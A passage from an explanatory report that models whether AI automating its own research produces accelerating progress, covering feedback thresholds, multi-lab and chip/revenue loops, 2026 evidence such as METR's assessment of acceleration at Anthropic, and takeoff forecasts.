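When a is 3, R starts at 0.75, rises above one at x = 0.11 and drops below it again at x = 0.30, well before AGI. The amplifying phase is weak and short, yet AGI arrives 11 years sooner than without feedback. Even with a = 0.5, where R never comes near one, superintelligence arrives about 22 years sooner, so feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal.

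Burtsev set the pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and chose the feedback gains to produce different kinds of behaviour, so the years are not forecasts. Each amplifying phase also ends because Burtsev assumes that the paradigm has a fixed limit. In the Jones model, hardening stays constant at β, and a phase with R above one never ends.

A new paradigm could start the process again. In the row with a = 6, R falls to 1 at about x = 0.67. If a new architecture then doubled X from 1 to 2 and left the feedback gain unchanged, hardening would fall from 6 to 1.5 and R would jump to 4. Burtsev therefore expects that progress could come in several bursts.

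### Laboratories that learn from one another

An improvement in one laboratory can reach others through papers, shared software, staff who change jobs or access to the same models. Burtsev extends the reproduction number to this case with a matrix. Each entry is the feedback a laboratory receives from its own gains or another's, divided by the receiving laboratory's hardening.

Take two laboratories, each with an internal reproduction number of 0.7 and a transfer of 0.4 from the other:

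$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the first laboratory makes a gain of one unit, and each cycle takes both laboratories the same time. The gains in later cycles are:

| Cycle | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Total | First laboratory without exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
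| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.24 |

With exchange, the total gain grows by 10 percent per cycle instead of shrinking by 30 percent. The growth factor, 1.1, is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a particular mixture of gains without changing its proportions, and the dominant one determines long-run growth. Here the mixture is an equal gain in both laboratories, since each then receives 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as much in the next cycle. The other eigenvalue, 0.3, applies to the difference between the two laboratories' gains, so the first laboratory's lead shrinks by 70 percent per cycle as both advance.

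In this example, gains are amplified only if each laboratory learns from the other. If the second laboratory learned from the first but shared nothing in return, the dominant eigenvalue would fall to 0.7, and every small gain would eventually die away. More generally, two laboratories with internal numbers $K_{11}$ and $K_{22}$ below one amplify gains together only if the product of the two transfers between them exceeds $(1 - K_{11})(1 - K_{22})$. If both internal numbers are 0.7, the product must exceed 0.09, so transfers of just over 0.3 in each direction are enough.

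In a larger network, each connection can be weaker and the network can still cross the threshold. Five laboratories with internal numbers of 0.7 would cross it if the transfer between every pair were slightly more than 0.075. This assumes that improvements from different laboratories add up. If several laboratories discover the same method independently, exchanging it helps none of them, so the matrix can overstate the benefit of a large network.

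Burtsev simulated three networks that start from the weakly amplifying case with a = 3:

| Network | Research effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competing blocs of countries | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

Every laboratory in the open network starts with an internal number below one, and the network has the lowest research effort, yet it moves fastest from AGI to superintelligence. The competing blocs reach AGI first because they put in more effort. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of openness, since the connections, effort and delay all differ between the rows. Still, it suggests that a regulator who examined each company separately could miss feedback that exists only between companies.

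### Better chips and more of them

All these laboratories also depend on chips. In one set of simulations, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and that the available compute grows by about 28 percent a year. If the world has eight times the compute AGI needs when the software first reaches that level, it takes about ten more years to have enough for superintelligence. That causes no delay when a = 3, because the software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. When a = 15, the software would be ready in less than half a year, and the shortage of chips would then delay superintelligence by almost a decade.

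AI could shorten that wait by helping to design and make chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories and make the chips.

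They define three types of intelligence explosion by the loops required. A software explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip technology, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. They estimate the chances of accelerating progress as follows, on the assumption that AI has taken over the work and nobody deliberately slows it down:

| Type of explosion | Loop added | Chance that this loop suffices alone | Chance that the type accelerates |
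|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | 50% | 50% |
| AI-technology | Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Full-stack | Chip production | 80% | 90% |

For chip technology, they start from past returns to research of about 5. They cut this to 3 because human thinking accounts for only about 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research, then double it to 6 because better chips can run more AI researchers and train more capable ones. They lower it to 4 because the best ideas have already been used, and lower it again, by an unspecified amount, because experts think current chip technology is close to its physical limits. They still judge the result to be "comfortably above 1", but the last reduction could be large.

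Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill begin their case for the production loop with returns of exactly one. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. Returns rise above one if the robots also improve their own technology, and fall below one if scarce materials take more and more work to extract. They expect innovation to outweigh scarcity, as it has in the past. Their confidence in this loop depends on that expectation, but they don't measure either effect for an economy run by robots.

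The values of r for separate loops can be added because AI labour is the product of the number of chips, the quality of each chip and the efficiency of the software. If cumulative research grows by 10 percent a year, and software and chip technology each have returns of 0.6, both improve by about 6 percent a year. If the improved designs replace the old chips, AI labour grows by about 12 percent a year. Progress accelerates because this is faster than the growth of the research that produced the gains. With either loop alone, AI labour would grow by only about 6 percent a year.

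The loops may succeed or fail together. If more intelligence does little to help research, all of them are weaker, and if extra compute does little to make AI more intelligent, both chip loops are weaker. Such a correlation would fit the 75 percent estimate for an AI-technology explosion, because if the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would be enough on its own would already be about 83 percent.

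The sum of the loops' returns does not measure how fast gains grow. If a chip loop has a reproduction number of 1.5 but a gain takes three years to go around the loop, Burtsev's limit implies that a small gain needs at least five years to double. Chip technology could therefore push the total above one without causing a noticeable acceleration in the first year or two.

### Revenue that buys compute

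Even if AI doesn't help make chips, a company can earn more from a better model and use the money to buy more chips, which improve its AI further. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can operate across a whole economy or within a single company, and they consider it self-evident that it already operates within AI companies.

They derive a condition with three terms, which also assumes that stocks of compute and data grow in proportion to the revenue that pays for them. Take a company for which a 1 percent rise in AI capability speeds up research by 0.4 percent and raises revenue by 0.3 percent. A 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 1 percent, and the direct effect of efficiency on its own improvement is 0.5, so hardening is also 0.5. A 1 percent increase in training compute and data together raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent increase in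 research compute speeds up research by 0.3 percent. The strengths are then:

| Route | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI improves algorithms | 0.4 × 1 / 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Revenue buys training compute and data | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 / 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Total | | 1.13 |

Progress would slow down with the core loop alone, but adding the revenue loops takes it past the threshold. The route through training compute and data involves no new algorithms. Here, it could sustain acceleration on its own if revenue rose by more than 2 percent for every 1 percent rise in capability.

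These figures are only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the revenue loops add five elasticities to measure. These elasticities may also change over time. A company might earn a lot from the first AI that can do a common office task and much less from later improvements at it. It might also have to pay more per chip as its orders outgrow the supply.

### Explosive growth in a network of sectors

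*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the technological and economic loops in one general model. The model is in the tradition of Jones's but has many research sectors, and advances or automation in one can make research in another more productive. Higher output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive (super-exponential) if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

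As Cunningham and colleagues explain the method, it collects the elasticities in a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which one stock, such as software or training compute, grows faster when another stock is 1 percent larger. Acceleration requires a dominant eigenvalue above one. For example, let AI do all the research on software and chip technology, with λ = 0.6 and β = 1 in both sectors. A 1 percent improvement in either technology increases AI labour by 1 percent, which speeds up research in both sectors by 0.6 percent. The growing difficulty of research exactly cancels the direct benefit of earlier ideas because β is one, so the matrix is

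$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's dominant eigenvalue is 1.2, which is also the sum of the two sectors' returns of 0.6 each. With other values of β, the eigenvalue and the sum can differ, but for two sectors of this kind they always fall on the same side of one.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Such limited automation in other sectors may matter because returns add across sectors. If AI does 5 percent of the research in a sector with returns of 4, that sector contributes about 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to the total, enough to lift software returns of 0.85 above the threshold.

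They find that tasks AI cannot do don't overturn the result as long as automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's model, where the pace of automation determines whether people remain a bottleneck. The forecast therefore depends on an assumption about future automation as well as on past returns to research.

The six years are best read as the time by which the model must stop being accurate, since chip factories cannot keep shortening their cycles as Ord's theorem would require. How much growth would occur before then depends on the speed of each loop, which the threshold does not include. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out when they calibrate their own model, partly because they expect these loops to be slower than the algorithmic one.

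## How strong the feedback is in 2026

Measuring the core loop requires knowing how much a more capable model raises research productivity and how much capability the extra research adds. The second is easier to estimate, because public data show how capability has responded to more compute. Evidence on how much AI helps research consists of staff surveys, counts of code and, since November 2026, an outside investigation of one company's internal records.

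### What one ECI point has to be worth

To calibrate their model, Cunningham and colleagues place a single quantity, research effort, between AI capability and algorithmic progress. It combines the work of people, the chips that run experiments and the chips that run AI researchers. Acceleration sustains itself if

$$r \times u \times m > 1$$

where r is the returns to research, u is the proportional rise in research effort that comes with one more ECI point, and m is the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one. The product is the reproduction number R of the core loop.

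They calculate r, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, using a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. Growth in research effort is the average growth of staff and chips, weighted by how much companies spend on each. They take both to be tripling every year, so effort also triples whatever the weights are, and r is 1.

To estimate m, they compare many models' ECI scores with their training compute. The slope is about 6.5, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number.

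With these values, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each ECI point has to make research about 15 percent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Anthropic would have had to get about 15 percent more research done by switching to Opus 4.8.

Nobody has measured u directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate that starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic engineers surveyed for the system card of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which puts R at about 0.56. A gain of 15 percent per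 point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

The 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think u has been rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If u rose steadily from zero over the 16 points and averaged 9 percent, it ended at about 18 percent, which is above the threshold. The average is therefore weak evidence about the newest models.

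### How firm the two percentages are

The threshold of 15 percent depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and estimates of that differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list several. If the other inputs stay the same, they give these thresholds:

| Efficiency growth per year | What the estimate covers | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18% |
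| 3-fold | Pretraining (used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9 percent per point would be enough. An error in the growth of research effort could instead raise the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration omits this compute because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. Including it would raise the growth of effort, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

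As an average for the period, 9 percent is more likely to be too high than too low. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold speed-up very likely an overestimate. The speed-up also applies only to the engineers' own work, while research effort includes chips. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour and compute combine with an elasticity of substitution of one, quadrupling the staff's productivity raises research effort by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6. That is 2.9 percent per ECI point, about a fifth of what the condition requires. If AI only doubled the staff's productivity, the figure would be about 1.5 percent, roughly a tenth of what the condition requires.

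This may help to explain why other calculations find a much larger shortfall. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), calculates that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Going from 9 to 15 percent would take less than a doubling. The Cunningham model produces a gap of Naam's size if labour is counted as only a third of research effort.

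Spending data could provide a check that does not rely on engineers' self-reports. Older estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running more copies imply that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If a company spent its research budget efficiently and put a tenth of it into running AI researchers, one point would raise research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent. Even at the 30 percent estimate, about half the budget would have to go to running AI researchers before the loop could sustain itself. Companies do not publish this share, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among the figures that AI companies should release.

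### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

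The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on which models are included and how the trend is fitted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR considered one possible explanation for the lower figure, that Anthropic's early scores were too low. If so, part of the apparent acceleration comes from underestimating Anthropic's early models.

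Anthropic's estimates had been lower than METR's. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

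A few extra models can make a large difference because a single jump is hard to tell from a lasting change of pace in a short record. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and one breakthrough adds another 9. Progress that year is 1.9 times as fast as usual, but the next year it returns to 10 points. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could fit this pattern, with a jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise, but that the unreleased models rule it out. The unreleased models do make a single jump a less likely explanation, but one year is a short time to establish a new trend.

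### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026, but stresses that the guess is very uncertain. If it is right, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times what it was before.

Part of the argument is by elimination. METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. Research gets harder over time and progress has depended on growing compute, so without faster compute growth, a marked acceleration would normally require a large increase in some other input. AI labour is the obvious candidate. Interviews with staff were consistent with this. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant to human researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

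If compute grew no faster than before, progress in algorithms and data must have accelerated by more than a factor of two. In the Cunningham calibration, tripling algorithmic efficiency each year adds about 7 ECI points a year, and growing training compute about 4.5-fold adds another 10. For the total of 17 points to rise 1.9-fold while compute still adds 10, better algorithms and data have to add about 22 points, three times as many as before. Anthropic's mix may be different, but whenever steady compute growth contributes part of the total, algorithms and data have to accelerate by more than the total does.

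Attributing the acceleration to AI by ruling out other causes is less convincing for its first months. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. A company can improve its training data, hire unusually productive people or fix a long-standing mistake in its methods, and any of these would speed up progress without a feedback loop.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions for the same reason and because the information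 was commercially sensitive. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

Access to the full evidence did not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

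The index could also overstate or understate progress. It focuses on tasks with checkable answers, where AI may be improving fastest, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. But METR saw evidence that the index sometimes rises more slowly than the models' practical effects. It also concluded that a public risk report from Anthropic in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

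### The companies' automation figures

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. These figures are easier to collect than u, but estimating the strength of the feedback loop from any of them requires further assumptions.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on research as a whole. In every model he tried, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of research. For example, if coding accounts for 40 percent of research work and combines with the rest at an elasticity of substitution of one, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of $8^{0.4}$,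 or 2.3. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models as raters, so their errors could affect the result. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

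The task model of Aghion and colleagues can convert a share of work into a rough speed-up. If AI could do unlimited amounts of work on 26 percent of research tasks, research capacity would rise by a factor of 1.35 with an elasticity of substitution near zero, and by 2.2 with an elasticity of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. The actual gain is probably smaller because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and because running AI researchers uses compute. So the index could rise from almost nothing to a quarter of all research while the company's research became only a third faster.

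OpenAI reports a milestone instead of a percentage. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The Indian Express gives March 2028 as OpenAI's target for a full AI researcher. Such an intern could save a lot of labour, but the milestone does not measure how much faster OpenAI's models improve as a result.

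In tests, models' research skill varies widely by type of work. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of recent system cards, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. If debugging remains slow, better decisions will raise u by less than the comparison suggests.

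### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Much of the evidence on u comes from asking people how much AI helps them, and their estimates can be very large. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. If these answers measured research effort, the doubling would meet the 15 percent threshold if the newer model scored less than five ECI points above Mythos 5.

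According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. In an early 2025 experiment, METR had compared developers' estimates with the time they actually took. AI slowed the developers down, but they overestimated the time savings from AI by 40 percentage points on average, according to METR's report on its 2026 survey of technical workers.

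The 2026 survey asked 349 technical workers how AI tools had changed the value of their work. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI, and the workers expected the effect to grow. METR doubts that the gains are this large. Respondents had to imagine what they would have done without AI, and surveys have tended to find larger gains than field experiments.

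Asking about value rather than speed avoids one source of exaggeration. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take. She is ten times as fast at making charts, but without AI she might have made only the one she needed. If the other nine add little, her research has barely improved. Changes in what people choose to do also make it hard to say how many hours AI has saved.

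Even an accurate figure for engineering would overstate the effect on AI progress. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Claude Mythos, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, research also needs compute, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. For example, engineering might be three quarters of research labour, labour 60 percent of research input and algorithms 70 percent of progress. With elasticities of substitution of one, making engineering 1.6 times as fast would then multiply effective research labour by 1.42, the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.24 and the pace of overall progress by 1.16.

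Working backwards through the same steps gives the engineering speedup that METR's result for Anthropic implies. If algorithms account for 70 percent of progress and AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, algorithmic progress would have had to double. With the same shares for labour and engineering, engineering would have had to become about 4.7 times as fast. Estimates well above the fourfold figure in the Mythos Preview card are therefore not absurd for October, although AI may also have helped with parts of research other than engineering.

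Controlled experiments would be better evidence than surveys, but they have become harder to run. METR tried to repeat its early experiment, in which developers did some tasks with AI and others without, and reported in February 2026 that the choice of tasks had distorted the results. If developers leave out the tasks they least want to do without AI, the experiment misses the cases where AI saves the most time and underestimates its effect. METR suggested short, intensive experiments with higher pay, so that more people would follow the rules.

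Companies have also used surveys to argue that acceleration is limited. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its May 2026 review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

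### What a doubled pace implies

An acceleration caused by AI can stop at a new constant pace. Suppose that a company's staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, and that these alone would improve its models by 10 ECI points a year. With feedback, those gains make research more productive and bring a further 10R points, which bring 10R² more, and so on. If R is below one, the pace eventually settles at

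$$10\,(1 + R + R^2 + \dots) = \frac{10}{1-R}.$$

| R | Points per year once the pace has settled | Compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 1.25 times |
| 0.47 | 19 | 1.9 times |
| 0.56 | 23 | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | never settles | – |

An R of 0.47 is therefore enough to explain all of the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. If AI accounts for only 80 percent of it, 0.42 is enough. The rough estimate of 9 percent per ECI point, with its R of 0.56, would eventually produce a larger speed-up than METR found. In all these cases, progress would slow down if the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing.

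The same doubling could also be an early stage of self-sustaining acceleration. The formula assumes that R is constant and that the pace has already settled, so it can only give an R below one for METR's figure. A company whose R had recently passed one would reach twice its old pace and then keep accelerating. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. That could mean that Anthropic's progress is still approaching a new constant pace, or that R itself is rising.

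Longer records could help separate these possibilities. If staff and chips grow steadily and R stays below one, the yearly gains should level off. If R is above one, the gains should keep growing, even after the company stops adding staff and chips. Analysts would have to measure both capability and inputs over several development cycles, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

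## What the models imply for a fast takeoff

AI progress at a company whose feedback has passed the threshold will keep accelerating, but the next thousandfold improvement could take ten years or ten weeks. To turn a growth model into a takeoff forecast, a modeller has to choose a starting pace, a value for the returns to research r, a limit on how good software can get, and a path by which AI takes over the research.

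### From an equation to a date

The supplement to the policy paper by Chan and colleagues contains a short forecast of this kind. It assumes that AI does all AI research, that compute and data are never scarce, and that the difficulty of research follows the Jones model. The inputs are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI. With these values, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, and takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at the old pace would then take about five weeks.

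The λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the increase below twofold. With the more usual λ of 0.6 and the same r of 1.39, β is 0.43 and each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the one before. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 37 months, so two forecasters who agree on r can differ by a factor of two on how long it will take.

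The forecast may also start too slowly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. That would give OpenAI the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million, while leading companies employ thousands. With λ = 0.6, a thousandfold increase in research labour would make progress 63 times as fast, if experiments could keep up.

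Davidson and Houlden's simulation of a software intelligence explosion includes such a jump. It begins when AI can do all AI research. It draws the initial speed-up from 2 to 32 times and r from 0.4 to 3.6, and places the limit between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements away. The next table uses a simplified version in which the limit is ten tenfold improvements away, r falls steadily to zero on the way there, λ is 0.6, and every gain takes effect at once. Software was doubling every 4.5 months before automation. The figures are improvements in software over the first year, compared with about sixfold at the old pace.

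| Initial speed-up | r starts at 0.8 | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17-fold | 70-fold | 50,000-fold |
| 8 times | 540-fold | 160,000-fold | 700 million-fold |
| 32 times | 12,500-fold | 6 million-fold | 1.7 billion-fold |

In the middle column, progress accelerates but peaks at only 23 percent above its starting pace before r drops below one. Almost all of the speed comes from the initial jump. In the right-hand column, acceleration matters much more, because r stays above one until software has improved 100,000-fold.

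### Whether, how fast and how far

An intelligence explosion raises three separate questions that people often treat as one. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on whether r is above one. How fast progress goes in calendar time depends mainly on the initial speed-up, the difference between λ and β, and the length of each development cycle. How far it goes depends on the limit, and on whether chips or data run short before progress reaches it.

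Software can improve more in a year when progress is slowing than when it is accelerating. With r at 0.8 and an eightfold initial speed-up, progress slows from the first day, but software still improves 540-fold in a year. With r at 1.2 and a twofold initial speed-up, progress accelerates at first, but software improves 70-fold. The first year's improvement also depends on how far away the limit is. In the central case, the limit is 10 tenfold improvements away, and software improves 160,000-fold in the first year. If the limit is 6 tenfold improvements away, software improves 8,000-fold, and if it is 16 away, about 5 million-fold.

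A large improvement in software may also bring smaller gains in what AI can do. Chan and colleagues note that an AI agent can quickly test a change to a training method, while progress in biology may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. AI systems might therefore become superhuman at cyber attacks or mathematics long before they are superhuman at everything.

### Davidson's model of 2023

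Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework for Open Philanthropy covers an earlier period than the software simulation, from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson estimated how much the effective compute used in training would have to increase between the two, then how quickly the largest training run would grow by that amount.

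Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, with anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. The evidence was indirect. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, for a factor of about 100,000. He also compared human brain sizes with intelligence scores, which gave a factor of only about 100 after what he called a heroic extrapolation.

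The model estimates the length of takeoff in several steps:

| What the calculation includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Growing human investment, simple version | 8 years |
| Growing human investment, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI that helps with research and economic growth | 5 years |
| Median over many random draws of the inputs | about 3 years |

AI's help makes takeoff about two and a half times as fast. Takeoff lasts between 0.8 and 12.5 years in the middle 80 percent of the draws. The median is lower than the best-guess scenario partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. For example, the gap cannot be very large if human-level AI needs little compute.

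The date of takeoff depends heavily on how much compute human-level AI needs. Davidson's central estimate was $10^{36}$ operations with 2020 algorithms, and the median date for human-level AI was 2043. In a comment on the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a reader who had been working with $3 \times 10^{29}$, about three million times less, entered his own inputs and got a singularity in mid-2028.

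Davidson also thought that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI within a year, because human-level AI would increase research effort more than tenfold and software was already doubling about once a year. This assumes that progress responds strongly to effort. With λ = 0.6, ten times the effort would at first bring about four doublings a year, instead of the ten expected if progress were proportional to effort. However, a tenfold increase is a conservative estimate of what millions of AI researchers would add.

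The framework leaves out delays in training and deploying AI, and this omission makes takeoff look faster. It does include tasks that need machines or compute instead of labour. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour without extra capital could make hardware research progress about 100 times as fast but increase world output only about sixfold.

### A software explosion from full automation

Davidson and Houlden leave out the years before full automation and hold the stock of chips fixed. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined gains from better software and growing compute in one year at recent rates.

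The initial speed-up and r affect these results most, as in the table above. The range for r includes values above and below 1, but a fast start can produce three years of progress in one year even if progress is slowing down. So the 60 percent is not the probability that acceleration sustains itself.

The limit matters most for the extreme outcomes, and it is the least certain input. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the paper's two authors says he asked various people how far AI could improve on the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the results. He agrees with a critic that the true uncertainty is much larger than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range should also include nearer limits, which would end some explosions sooner.

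### Coding first, then research taste

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the periods before and after full automation in a single model, with compute growing throughout. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid takeoff. The model has three stages. AI first automates coding, then becomes as good as the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. After that, AI does all the research and improves towards superintelligence.

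The model treats coding and taste differently because a company with a limited number of chips can run only so many experiments. Once AI writes code almost instantly, faster coding adds little, but better taste still makes each experiment more valuable. Progress could therefore accelerate through taste alone if AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, a scenario the group calls a taste-only singularity.

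With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improved. This corresponds to a feedback exponent p of about 0.74 if the speed-up is the measure of capability. But in 38 percent of simulations, successive doublings get shorter. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70 percent as long as the one before, which corresponds to p of about 1.5.

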